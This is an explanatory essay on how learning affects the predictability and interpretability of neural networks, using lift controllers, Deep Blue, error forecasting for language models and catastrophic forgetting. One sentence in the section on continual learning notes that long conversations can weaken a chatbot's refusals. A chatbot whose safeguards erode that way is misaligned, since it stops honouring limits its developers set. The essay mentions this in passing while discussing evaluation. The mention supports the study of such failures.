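# Predictability, adaptability and interpretability in neural networks

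## Machines that learn, and the question they raise

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program themselves, but for a neural network they write only the arithmetic that combines the weights with an input, plus a training procedure that automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, and so are many programs that recognise images, play games or control machinery.

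The attraction of learning is adaptability, a system's capacity to change its behaviour to suit conditions its makers did not build or train it for. But learning may reduce predictability, which is how well a given person can say in advance what the system will do or where it will fail. It may also reduce interpretability, which is how well a person can understand, from the network's internals, how it produces its outputs.

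### How training sets the weights

The simplest case has one weight. Suppose a program estimates how many seconds a lift takes to climb some number of floors. It multiplies the number of floors by a weight *w*, which starts at an arbitrary value of 1. The first example is a trip of 2 floors that took 6 seconds. The program estimates 2 seconds, which is 4 too few. The usual measure of error is the square of this gap, which is 16.

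Calculus gives the slope of that error as *w* changes. Here it is −16, which means that raising *w* a little will lower the error. The procedure therefore takes a small step that way:

new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1.8, the estimate rises to 3.6 seconds and the error drops to 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 2.28, and after enough steps it settles at 3. The program now allows three seconds per floor, a rule that nobody wrote into it.

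Larger networks repeat this for every weight at once. Their units sit in layers, and each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple bend (commonly, replacing a negative total with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. Without the bends, any stack of layers would reduce to a single round of multiplying and adding. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives a small example with one input, one output and 32 units between them, which makes 64 weights. Every setting of those weights produces a different behaviour, and training searches among the settings. If the step size shrinks to zero, the search stops and the weights stay as they are.

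Anyone can read the rule from a network with one weight, but this soon stops being true as weights are added. In November 2026 the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* gave −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as sample weights, and said that even a specialist would struggle to tell from such figures what a model was trained to do. It also reported a claim by Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had recognised from the weights alone that a small network played the video game Pong. The networks Astra examined were thousands of times smaller than Astra, so the claim provides little evidence yet about reading a large one.

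### A bank of lifts

When somebody presses a button on a landing in an office tower with six lifts, the controller must choose which lift to send without knowing how many people are waiting or where they want to go. *Submodular Function Maximization for Group Elevator Scheduling* (2017) divides lift traffic into travel up from the lobby, down to the lobby and between floors, and gives a possible lunchtime mix of 45% up, 45% down and 10% between floors. The mix changes often through the day and is hard to detect accurately.

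A conventional lift controller follows a written rule. Under one rule that many buildings still use, the controller estimates how long each lift would take to deliver the new passenger, adds the delay this would cause passengers already travelling, and sends the lift with the lowest total. An engineer can find out why lift 4 came by redoing the calculation.

Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025), in *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, replaced that rule with a network. They worked in a simulator of a six-lift, fifteen-floor building at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, based on button presses from June 2023. The network takes in 28 numbers describing the floor and direction of the call, the time of day, the day of the week, and each lift's position, speed, load and busyness. It then has three layers of 128, 512 and 256 units. The largest version has 41 outputs, one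 for every way of sending one, two or three of the six lifts. Counting the connections in that version gives about 210,000 weights.

Nobody knows which lift would have been best for each call, so the training procedure uses rewards instead of correct answers, a method called reinforcement learning. The simulator subtracts 0.01 points for every tenth of a second that a passenger spends waiting or riding, or that a lift spends moving. It adds 2 points when a passenger boards and 2 more when the passenger arrives. Each of the network's outputs estimates the total reward that will follow from choosing a particular lift. When the next call comes, the procedure compares the earlier estimate with the reward received since then plus 0.95 times the network's new estimate of future reward. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, which is the error. Training ran for ten million decisions.

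The learned controller beat the written rule by about 2 seconds per passenger, or roughly 10%, but used more energy. It also learned to send fewer lifts to each call in busy periods, apparently to keep the others free for upcoming calls. This policy isn't written anywhere in the code, so Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet inferred it from counts of lifts sent. The same counts showed extra lifts going out late at night, when one should have been enough. They could only suggest that the training data held too few night-time calls.

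All of this happened in simulation. A real installation would also need written rules for fires and for lifts out of service. Robert Crites and Andrew Barto had already trained networks to dispatch lifts in the 1990s. *Marginalizing Out Future Passengers in Group Elevator Control* (2012) reports that they needed 60,000 hours of simulated running, nearly seven years, to cut waiting time by 2.65% for one pattern of traffic. The main change since then is that training has become cheaper.

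### Turing's ignorant teacher

Alan Turing would not have been surprised that the lift engineers had to study a controller they had built themselves. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by signals of reward and punishment. Whatever came just before a punishment would become less likely to recur, and whatever came before a reward more likely. He had tried this on a small scale, by his own account without much success.

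Turing wrote that the teacher of such a machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", yet may still be able to predict to some extent what it will do. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Later discussion often conflates prediction with understanding, but Turing had already recognised that a person can predict what a system will do without understanding it, as most people do with their friends.

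The separation works the other way round too. Turing put a short program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. He understood the program because he had written it, but it was opaque to everyone else, so anyone who claims that a machine is predictable has to specify who can predict it.

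He also conjectured that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of computation, but not so far as to become random or fall into pointless loops. He thought that learned processes never give completely certain results, because if they did, they could not be unlearned. These remarks are an early form of the claim that learning makes a system less predictable, but he gave little argument for them, and the claim needs a better defence.

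Turing also faced the objection, which still puzzles newcomers, that a machine's rules cannot change if they fully describe how it will react. He replied that the rules that change are valid only temporarily. In a neural network, these are the weights. The arithmetic and the training procedure stay as the programmer wrote them, so much depends on when the weights may change.

### Four ways to adapt after release

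In the Amsterdam simulator, the controller's weights stopped changing when training ended, making it what engineers call a frozen model. A frozen model can still adapt, because its behaviour also depends on its input. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet tested their frozen controller in a busier building, with groups of passengers 1.5 times and then twice as large as in training. It sent fewer lifts to each call, and waits grew but stayed shorter than under the written rule. For an LLM, the input is its context, which includes instructions, documents, examples and the conversation so far. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), all adaptation has to come from the context when the weights are fixed. This adaptation lasts only while the text remains in the context.

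Stored notes make adaptation last longer. A lift controller might log that the ninth floor empties at four on Tuesdays, and receive that entry as an extra input every Tuesday. ChatGPT has kept notes on its users since April 2024, at first mostly when a user asked. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that writes the notes from past chats and updates them over time, for example by changing a planned July trip to a past one after it has happened. Users can read a summary and correct it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a similar process that rewrites notes between sessions for agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks with some independence. Developers can choose to check the changes before they take effect.

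There is some evidence that notes alone can produce real improvement. *Learning on the Job* (2026), from a firm that sells memory systems, paired two frozen models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, with a store of plain-language rules drawn from earlier successes, failures and corrections. Success rates rose as the store filled, but stayed flat for the same models without it. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that if a system only ever adds to its notes and rereads them all, the text it must process grows with every problem solved, whereas fetching a limited selection keeps the length constant. Notes have the advantage over weights that a person can read them, but reading a note does not show how the frozen network will act on it.

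A developer can also replace a model with a newly trained version. The lift company might collect a year of button presses, adjust the weights and install the result. Any change to the weights after the first training is an update, and the most common kind is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Behdin and colleagues call the usual cycle "train-then-fix" and draw its performance as a sawtooth, with results that decline as the world drifts away from the training data and recover when someone retrains the model. They write that most LLM providers train on fixed collections of data and release new models every few months. Some cycles are far shorter. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its code-completion model on users' responses every hour and a half to two hours, and reports a new version of Composer, its coding model, every five hours.

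Finally, a system can change its own weights while it is working. A lift that did this would run on slightly different weights at noon than at nine, with no installation in between. The taxi-hailing company Lyft introduced something close to this in 2021, when it began matching drivers to riders with a method that learns from each outcome in real time. Behdin and colleagues credit the method with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. They also quote Lyft's engineers as saying that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and Lyft ran long experiments before it used the system everywhere. Cursor's two-hour cycle is only slightly different, in that it produces a finished version that somebody could test, even if briefly, before it takes over.

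### What the large language models do

The big deployed LLMs adapt through context, stored notes and new versions. As far as the public record shows, their weights do not change during use. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, state that the major platforms never adjust weights for individual users. These researchers have a reason to stress the point because they are promoting an alternative, and some of them work for a company in the field. But their claim fits the descriptions from OpenAI and Anthropic, which say that their systems edit notes.

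Models that store what they learn in their weights exist in the laboratory. Dennis and colleagues had an LLM extract facts from long software-development conversations and write practice dialogues about them. They then fine-tuned a small add-on set of weights on the dialogues, a process they envision running every night. Without access to the conversation, the fine-tuned model answered 80.4% of 1,146 questions correctly. The same model scored 36.8% when working from a summary that had been compressed three times, and 90.1% with the full original conversation. The users were simulated, and another LLM wrote the conversations, drew up the questions and marked the answers. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) proposes an offline phase in which a model moves what it has learned from its context into its weights. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next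 Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the experiments used small open models, and Google has made no statement about deployment.

*Memento-Skills* attributes the practice of freezing weights to the expense and complexity of constant retraining. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a reason that bears more directly on trust. A released model gathers test results, security reviews and outside approvals that all refer to its exact weights, so they no longer describe the model once the weights change. If that is right, cheaper computing alone will not persuade developers to let their models keep learning after release.

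### Three questions for the owner of the tower

Suppose the tower's owner is offered lifts that keep learning after installation. Can anyone predict what they will do? A new tenant may bring four hundred people to the twelfth floor, and the owner would like to know beforehand whether someone on the third will then wait ten minutes. Tests on last year's traffic evaluated the system with last year's weights, which have changed as it kept learning.

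Can anyone read how the lift controller works from its 210,000 weights? The Amsterdam paper describes the controller's rush-hour behaviour but offers only a guess at the reason for its late-night behaviour. An engineer who could find both behaviours in the weights would know whether the late-night one was harmless or an early sign of a worse problem.

Can anyone limit what the lifts learn? The owner may want them to learn where to wait on a Monday morning, but not that neglecting a remote floor shortens the average wait. A limit set in advance would have to allow the first and prevent the second, even in traffic that nobody has seen yet. A court deciding who is responsible for an injury will also care whether such a limit was possible and whether anyone set it.

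## What it means for an AI system to be predictable

A claim that a machine is predictable has to specify who is predicting, as Turing's number program showed, and what they are predicting. For example, the owner of an office tower with six lifts may want to know whether somebody on the third floor will wait ten minutes for one. She would hardly care which lift comes, but an engineer looking for a fault might.

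### What to predict, and who predicts it

A person might want to predict a system's exact output, such as that lift 4 will leave for the third floor at 9.02. Often they only need to predict the eventual outcome, such as an average wait of under a minute. For systems that give answers, such as LLMs or programs that read X-rays, it is usually most useful to predict whether the next answer will be right.

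A system's outputs can be easy to predict while its errors are very hard to predict. If a spam filter marks every message as genuine, anyone can predict its output, but predicting which labels are wrong means finding the spam, which was the filter's job. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about any classifier that always gives the same label. Making a system simpler therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors become easier to predict.

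How well people can predict a system also depends on what they know. The developer of the lift controller can replay the morning's button presses through a copy of it and get the exact dispatches. The building manager has no copy but has learned that Mondays are slow. A visitor on the third floor has only the display above the door. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, concludes that predictability varies with the person's capacity to understand the system and with the environment, and is neither static nor universally measurable. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky are most concerned with people in the visitor's position, and want algorithms with social functions to be predictable to those they govern.

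### Deep Blue

In 1997 the IBM chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that its programmers could not have stored a good move for every position, because chess has too many positions. Even if they had, Deep Blue would have played only the moves they thought good, and they were not champions. To build a player stronger than themselves, they had to give up predicting its moves.

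In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account, Deep Blue's programmers could not say how it would answer a particular attack on its king, because it worked out the consequences of each move more accurately than they could. They could still expect it to win, because they had justifiable confidence that its moves would tend to lead to positions that the rules of chess count as wins.

To be confident that Deep Blue would beat Kasparov, its programmers needed a definition of winning exact enough to program, which chess supplies. They also needed reason to believe that the machine chose moves because they tended to lead to a win, and they had it because they had written the search themselves. Finally, they needed evidence that the machine searched well enough to beat this opponent. Knowing its goal was not enough, because an earlier version with the same goal had lost a match to Kasparov in 1996.

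Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe how a toaster's designer makes it safe by picturing bread meeting a heating element, though the toaster may still catch fire if somebody puts cloth in it. But the designer of a system that acts in thousands of unforeseen situations cannot picture them all. They argue that safety checks on such a system must therefore establish what it is trying to do. They imagine an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings, but promises that it is very safe. His promise is no more trustworthy than an alchemist's promise about the Philosopher's Stone unless it rests on a procedure that would not pass an unsafe design.

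Deep Blue is a favourable case for this argument because people wrote its goal by hand and it dealt only with a chessboard. The developers of the Amsterdam lift controller specified a reward, but the reward only shaped the network's weights during training. That does not prove the trained network is aiming at the reward, and the extra lifts it sent out late at night are a reason to doubt that it is. Until someone can check such a system's aims more directly, confidence about its outcomes has to come mostly from tests.

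### A measure of predictability

Zhou and colleagues ask how well someone can predict whether an AI system's result will be good, rather than exactly what it will be. They call a good result "valid", which can mean that an answer is correct, a journey is safe or a reply is inoffensive.

Their illustration has six self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%, so the average would not help a passenger choose between them. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is. Two more depend on both, and the last two fail in no pattern that a simple formula can capture. A passenger in the car that fails on winding roads can look at a map before setting off to judge whether it is likely to fail on that route.

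To measure this, the predictor states a probability of success before each case. Afterwards the outcome counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The square of the gap between forecast and outcome is the Brier score, and lower scores are better. A system's unpredictability is then the best score that anyone could get with a given kind of predictor:

unpredictability = lowest average of (forecast − outcome)² among the predictors allowed

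Predictability depends on which predictors are allowed, so a phenomenon can look unpredictable until somebody tries a better method. Zhou and colleagues fix a family of predictors and set limits on data, memory, time and computing. The car that struggles with bends is highly predictable with a formula that uses one feature of the road, but the cars that struggle with both bends and fog become predictable only when the formula can use two.

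If a system's behavior is partly random, no amount of computing can eliminate all error in predicting it. Suppose a system succeeds on each case independently with probability 0.7. The best forecast is always 0.7, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If no chance is involved, a perfect predictor exists in principle, but finding it may take more computing than anyone has.

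Zhou and colleagues call the conditions under which a predictor expects a system to work the "validity envelope". A self-driving car that fails in fog is still useful on clear days if its failures can be predicted well enough. People can therefore deploy a system that is far from robust, provided somebody keeps it within that envelope.

Predictability cannot be the only aim, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. A system that never fails is too, but real systems lie in between, and a more accurate one may have errors that are harder to foresee. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest of navigation tasks for AI agents, an entry called Sparklemotion had higher accuracy than one called Juohmaru but much worse predictability. Zhou and colleagues suggest plotting accuracy against predictability, and say Juohmaru could be preferable when both are considered.

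### Fewer errors, or errors that somebody can foresee

Suppose a pharmacy is choosing between two systems that read handwritten prescriptions. Out of 100 prescriptions, system A misreads 10, and nothing identifies those 10 beforehand. System B misreads 20, but a check flags 19 of them before anyone fills the prescriptions, and it flags no correct readings.

A has a validity of 90% and B only 80%. The best available forecast for A is a 0.9 chance of success every time, which gives an unpredictability of 0.09. B's unpredictability is about 0.01, because the flags identify nearly all its failures.

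If a pharmacist rereads whatever B flags and gets it right, B lets 1 misreading through, compared with 10 for A. Avoiding those 9 errors takes 19 rereadings, so B is better if one rereading is less than about 47% as bad as one uncaught error, which is surely true for prescriptions.

A is better when nobody can act on a flag. If the machine had to dispense overnight with no staff, B would hand out 20 wrong medicines and A 10. A is also better when mistakes are trivial and checking takes a lot of effort, as with a program that picks the next song. False alarms also favor A. If B's check flagged 40 correct readings as well, the pharmacist would have to reread 59 prescriptions, and B would be better only if the burden of rereading each one were less than about 15% of the harm of an error, down from 47%.

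The pharmacy could also pass B's flagged prescriptions to A. If those 19 are no harder for A than the rest, A will misread about two of them, for a total of about three errors without the pharmacist's help. But if the same bad handwriting is hard for both programs, all ten of A's errors might be among the 19, and the total would be 11.

Zhou and colleagues argue that predictability should take priority over performance. The example supports this claim only where somebody has the time and means to respond to a warning. In emergency braking, a warning half a second before an error may be useless, although a driver warned before the journey could still stay at home.

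System A's errors resemble what UNIDIR calls "known unknowns", failures of autonomous systems that are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Its owner knows that A will make about ten errors but not where. "Impossible" may be too strong, because someone with more records might discover that A misreads green ink, which would make some of its errors foreseeable without any change to A.

### Determinism, reliability and understandability

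A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and starting state. A reliable system does its job nearly all the time. A lift that jams whenever the temperature falls below freezing is unreliable, but anyone who knows the temperature can predict when it will jam. A system is understandable if a person can follow why it produces its outputs. Turing had already distinguished this kind of understanding from prediction.

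*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) examined predictability and understandability together for military AI. According to UNIDIR's summary of the report, AI should do what people expect and, as a separate requirement, do it "for intelligible reasons". *Mystery Machines* (UNIDIR, 2020), which announced the report, says that the meanings of "predictability" and "understandability" were still significantly ambiguous for intelligent systems.

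Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. The drone may be exceptionally reliable and have high technical predictability, but the people who launch it cannot say exactly what it will do because they don't know what is in the tunnels. He calls this operational unpredictability and thinks all autonomous systems have some of it, because their purpose is to deal with situations their operators cannot anticipate.

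Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, replies that nobody can say what a soldier sent into the tunnels will do without knowing what the soldier will meet there. Even a program with a fixed output for each input is unpredictable to someone who doesn't know which inputs it will receive. Wood argues that the test should be whether people can predict what a system will do given various inputs. He adds that soldiers mainly need to know when a weapon will work and when it won't, which training can teach them, while explanations mostly help the engineers who design and repair it. He limits his argument to systems that do not learn while in use.

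Wood's version of the question is better, but it assumes that an operator can recognise the inputs that matter. An operator can learn that the drone turns back at flooded passages, but would find it much harder to learn how a system behaves if it responds differently to inputs that look the same to a person.

### A chaotic program, a parcel sorter and a frozen language model

A simple program takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeats. Starting from 0.3, it produces 0.84, then 0.5376, and after 20 rounds about 0.942. Starting from 0.300001, it produces about 0.033 after 20 rounds. The program is deterministic and every step is easy to understand. Somebody who knows the exact starting number can predict the result by running a copy, but somebody who has measured it to only five decimal places cannot. As with Deep Blue, both can still make general predictions,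 such as that the number will stay between 0 and 1 and that about a third of the values over a long run will fall below 0.25.

Suppose a neural network has sorted parcels at a depot for eight years and sent about 2 in every 1,000 to the wrong van. Although nobody can follow how it works, the manager can forecast next month's number of errors fairly well, but not which parcels it will missort. The forecast relies on next month's parcels resembling the earlier ones. If the depot takes on a customer who prints labels in an alphabet new to the network, the eight-year record is very little help in predicting how it will sort that customer's parcels. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between training conditions and conditions of use.

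As a last case, suppose a frozen language model always picks the most probable next word, so each wording of a question gets the same answer every time. A patient asks it whether she can take ibuprofen with her other medicine, and it answers yes. Her husband asks whether ibuprofen is all right "on top of" the same medicine, and it answers no. The model is deterministic, but neither the patient nor her husband could have predicted the disagreement, because to them it was one question. With the weights frozen, a test of one wording stays valid for that wording, but it doesn't establish how the model will answer another. A developer could discover the problem by running both questions, but would first have to think of trying both wordings.

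A prompt may itself help predict whether a language model will answer it incorrectly. The model assigns a probability to each piece of text it reads as well as to each piece it writes, so a program can measure how improbable a prompt is under the model. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) used such measurements to predict errors on five benchmarks before the model produced an answer. For larger models, the predictions improved when the measurements focused on the part of the sentence that mattered, such as an idiom. Simple averages over the whole prompt were often weak predictors, especially for idioms and metaphors.

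### How well can anyone forecast a model's errors?

A forecaster can be a person, the model itself or a separate program trained on past results. Zhou and colleagues report that human ratings of difficulty predict where LLMs fail, but that people make poor use of these difficulty judgements when they try to spot the errors.

Separate programs could already predict fairly well whether older models would succeed at a task. In a 2022 experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe, a small predictor estimated the chance that each of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 would complete a data-formatting task correctly, before the model attempted it. Rejecting every task with an estimated chance below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining tasks was 69.2%, up from 55.2%. The models' own confidence gave slightly better forecasts, with Brier scores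 of 0.096 to 0.122 against 0.125 to 0.144. But measuring that confidence required running the model first, which cost money that the separate predictor saved.

Later work casts more doubt on models' ability to predict their own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of success before each of 1,140 Python coding tasks. Every model was overconfident. Among the Claude models, overconfidence tended to fall as general capability rose, while the Llama and GPT models showed no trend.

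A model that gives itself a 60% chance on every task and succeeds on 60% of them is not overconfident, but its estimates don't show which tasks it will fail. Researchers measure how well estimates separate failures from successes with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure is rated riskier than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. In tests where models estimated their own chances of success, most of the Claude models had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models, although only the Claude family showed improvement on this measure as capability increased. The tests excluded models that reason at length before answering, because such a model could have solved the task while it was supposed to be estimating its chances.

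Asking models to assess something other than their confidence may help predict their failures. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that, for most models, stated confidence was not the best self-assessment for predicting failure. Ratings of the effort a task required added the most to a forecast based on confidence, especially for open models on hard tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reported less success when models rated their own skill from a description of a task. Their estimates for individual cases were also often systematically too high or too low, but the more extreme estimates were more accurate, so a user could still benefit from ignoring the middling ones. Performance varied widely even between tasks built from the same dataset, so a good result on one is weak evidence about another.

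Forecasting a model's score on a whole benchmark brings other difficulties. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) examined the 100 largest errors in forecasts made from task descriptions. In 32 of them, the forecaster had underestimated how mistakes accumulate over several steps. For example, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten independent steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

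Predictability matters for agents, which may take dozens of steps to fix a fault in a program. Several research groups have built predictors that monitor an agent as it works and estimate whether it will fail, so that somebody can stop it early. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) casts doubt on what these predictors' scores mean. It cites a predictor that uses only information about the task, before the agent has done anything, and reaches an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. That is within the range reported for predictors that monitor the agent, so some of those may have learned little more than which problems are hard.

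*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) proposes a way to check. It covers 3,492 attempts by seven models, of which 994 failed, and concentrates on the 2,840 that were still running at step 20. The comparison score for each attempt is the share of 16 other models that failed the same problem, so it does not depend on anything the agent did. A company could use a forecast of difficulty to choose which problems to give its agents. At step 20, however, the company needs to know whether this attempt is going worse than another attempt at the same problem would, and a difficulty score is the same for both.

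## Whether adaptability must cost predictability

It is harder to forecast a model's errors from its record if its weights change during use, because the record describes earlier weights. Howell (1994), in *Predictability Versus Adaptability*, considered a version of this problem in computer systems with several million lines of code, such as those in aircraft, telephone networks and nuclear plants. These systems had to behave predictably in changing conditions, and their complexity made it more likely that some part would fail. Howell thought that a highly adaptive design could greatly help them cope.

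In real-time computing, a system counts as predictable if engineers can show at the design stage that it will meet every deadline as long as certain assumptions hold, such as that no more than two components fail at once. Adaptability matters most when such assumptions turn out to be false.

### The argument for a trade-off

For a system that learns, the argument goes like this:

1. What a learning system does depends on what it meets after release.
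2. Its makers cannot know what it will meet.
3. They can fully test a fixed system before release.
4. So making a system learn makes it less predictable.

The argument also has to assume that people cannot predict what a system will do if they don't know what it will encounter.

Any useful system responds to its input, so the behaviour of both frozen and learning systems depends on what they meet. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe the difference between them by giving each system an internal state. A frozen system's state never changes, so the same input always produces each output with the same probability, whereas a learning system's state carries traces of everything that came before.

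Suppose a lift controller distinguishes 1,000 situations. If it no longer learns, 1,000 tests cover them all. If it learns from every call, its response to the eleventh call may depend on the previous ten, which could have come in 1,000¹⁰ (10³⁰) different sequences, too many to test.

Freezing a network's weights doesn't completely prevent its behavior from changing. Pacchiardi and colleagues count conversations and stored notes as forms of continual learning because both change how a system responds later. Long conversations can already weaken a chatbot's refusals, even when its weights stay fixed.

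### A learner that anyone can predict

The number of possible histories matters much less if most of them lead to nearly the same behaviour. Suppose a lift learns how long to hold its doors open on the twelfth floor. After each stop it measures how many seconds the passengers needed, then moves its estimate a fraction *a* of the way towards the new reading:

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (new reading − old estimate)

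This is a running average, which factories use to monitor production. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* (2026), a manual for statistics software, gives the same rule in a slightly different form. Training a neural network with a single weight also follows this rule. The slope of the squared error is twice the gap between estimate and reading, so a step size of *a*/2 gives exactly this update.

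Another software manual, SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, gives the formula for the estimate. The latest reading has weight *a*, the one before it *a*(1 − *a*), the one before that *a*(1 − *a*)², and so on, and the starting value gets the remaining weight. The weights add up to 1, so the estimate always stays within the range of the starting value and the readings. If the sensor reports only times between 3 and 30 seconds and the estimate starts in that range, the lift's makers can prove, without knowing anything about the tenants, that the planned door-holding time will never exceed 30 seconds.

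They can also calculate how steady the estimate will be. Suppose the readings vary independently around an unchanging average. Variance, the usual measure of such scatter, is the average squared distance from the mean. Multiplying a reading by some share multiplies its variance by the square of that share, and the variances of independent readings add. In the long run, the estimate's variance is therefore the variance of one reading times

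*a*² + *a*²(1 − *a*)² + *a*²(1 − *a*)⁴ + … = *a*² / (1 − (1 − *a*)²) = *a* / (2 − *a*)

A small *a* gives a steady estimate but makes the lift slow to respond to a real change. After *n* new readings, the estimate is still off by a fraction (1 − *a*)ⁿ of any sudden change.

Suppose passengers need 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. Then a firm that moves goods on trolleys rents the floor, and the average rises to 20 seconds.

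| Fraction *a* | Noise variance, compared with one reading | Typical scatter of the estimate | Change still missed after ten readings | Average estimate after ten readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 0 | 0 seconds | 100% | 10 seconds |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 seconds | 35% | 16.5 seconds |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.3 seconds | 0.1% | 20 seconds |

When *a* is 0, anyone can predict the door time exactly, but the doors will keep closing on trolleys for as long as the firm stays. Raising *a* to 0.5 means nobody can predict what the estimate will be at noon on Thursday, though it will almost certainly be closer to what the passengers need.

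The best setting depends on how often the floor changes. If the average occasionally jumps by 10 seconds and the makers compare settings by total squared error, a setting of 0.5 does better than 0.1 when jumps come more often than about once in 88 readings. When jumps are rarer, 0.1 does better because its steadiness between jumps outweighs its slowness after them. The makers therefore need to know roughly how often changes happen, but not which firm will move in or when.

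The running average therefore shows that we can predict what a system will do without knowing what inputs it will receive. It also shows a trade-off, because no value of *a* makes the estimate both perfectly steady and quick to change.

### How far the example applies to neural networks

A network's step size, also called its learning rate, works somewhat like *a*, in that smaller steps disturb existing behaviour less but make the network slower to learn anything new. The running average's guarantees are harder to transfer to networks, because the influence of any early reading on the average shrinks at a known speed, whereas other learning rules can make the effects of early accidents permanent.

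A hypothetical music program starts with one jazz song and one folk song on its list. It repeatedly plays a song at random from the list, then adds another of the same kind. The share of jazz provably settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, so a listener who knows the rule perfectly can predict almost nothing about what the program will end up playing.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think something similar is plausible in AI systems that learn after release. Such a system may have several patterns of behaviour that are hard to leave, and tests that lead to one pattern don't show how it would behave in the others. It may also be chaotic, like the program that repeats 4*x*(1 − *x*), so that tiny differences in experience grow until forecasts fail. Evaluators can demonstrate chaos with two diverging runs but can't rule it out, however many runs they do. Even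 a proof about a system's long-run statistics may not help predict its behaviour this month. It is still unknown how common these problems are in practice, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to find out by putting learning systems through long simulated histories before release.

There is already some evidence that the order of experience matters in neural networks. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two driving planners, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path, on seven groups of recorded scenarios, one at a time. One planner scored 0.823 in simulated driving before the updates and 0.318 after updates that trained only small add-on sets of weights. With the groups in reverse order, it scored 0.776. Repeating the original order with different random choices in training gave 0.364, so the order made much more difference than the random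 choices did. A developer who knew the update rule and had all the data, but didn't know the order it would arrive in, could not have predicted whether the planner would remain usable.

### Forgetting old skills

One reason for such collapses is that training a network on something new can destroy skills it learned earlier. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and they call the general problem the stability-plasticity dilemma. Stability is the ability to keep performing well on earlier tasks, and plasticity is the ability to learn from new data.

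In the lift program with one weight, for example, training in the first building set the weight to 3 seconds per floor. If the program then trains only in a building with faster lifts, where each floor takes 1.5 seconds, the weight moves to 1.5 and the estimates for the first building become wrong, because a single weight cannot store both values.

The program could hold both rules if it had a second weight, which it would add to the first only in the new building. But training on the new building alone changes both weights equally, because both contributed equally to the error. They end at 2.25 and −0.75, which add up to the correct 1.5, but the estimate for the old building falls from 3 to 2.25. If the training data also includes trips from the old building, the weights settle at 3 and −1.5, and the program keeps both rules. To learn the new rule without forgetting the old one, the program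 needs both the extra weight and some information about the old task.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found the same two requirements in real networks. They trained a language model with two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding while keeping only the last three digits. With ordinary training, each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. They then tried replay. Before each new task, they saved a copy of the model, had the copy generate examples of the old tasks, and mixed these with the new training data. Replay eliminated the forgetting and didn't require storing any of the original examples.

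Replay worked less well when the model had little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with six million weights on about 17,000 tokens (pieces of text) per weight, then tried to improve its Spanish. It could learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without that loss.

They conclude that stability and plasticity are not inherently in conflict, which also limits the comparison with the running average. A low learning rate reduced forgetting but needed more training steps, as a small *a* would suggest. With replay, however, a network could train quickly at a high learning rate and still forget little. Forgetting also depends on the training method. In robot-control models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when the models learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, but catastrophic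 forgetting when they were instead trained on example actions with supervised learning.

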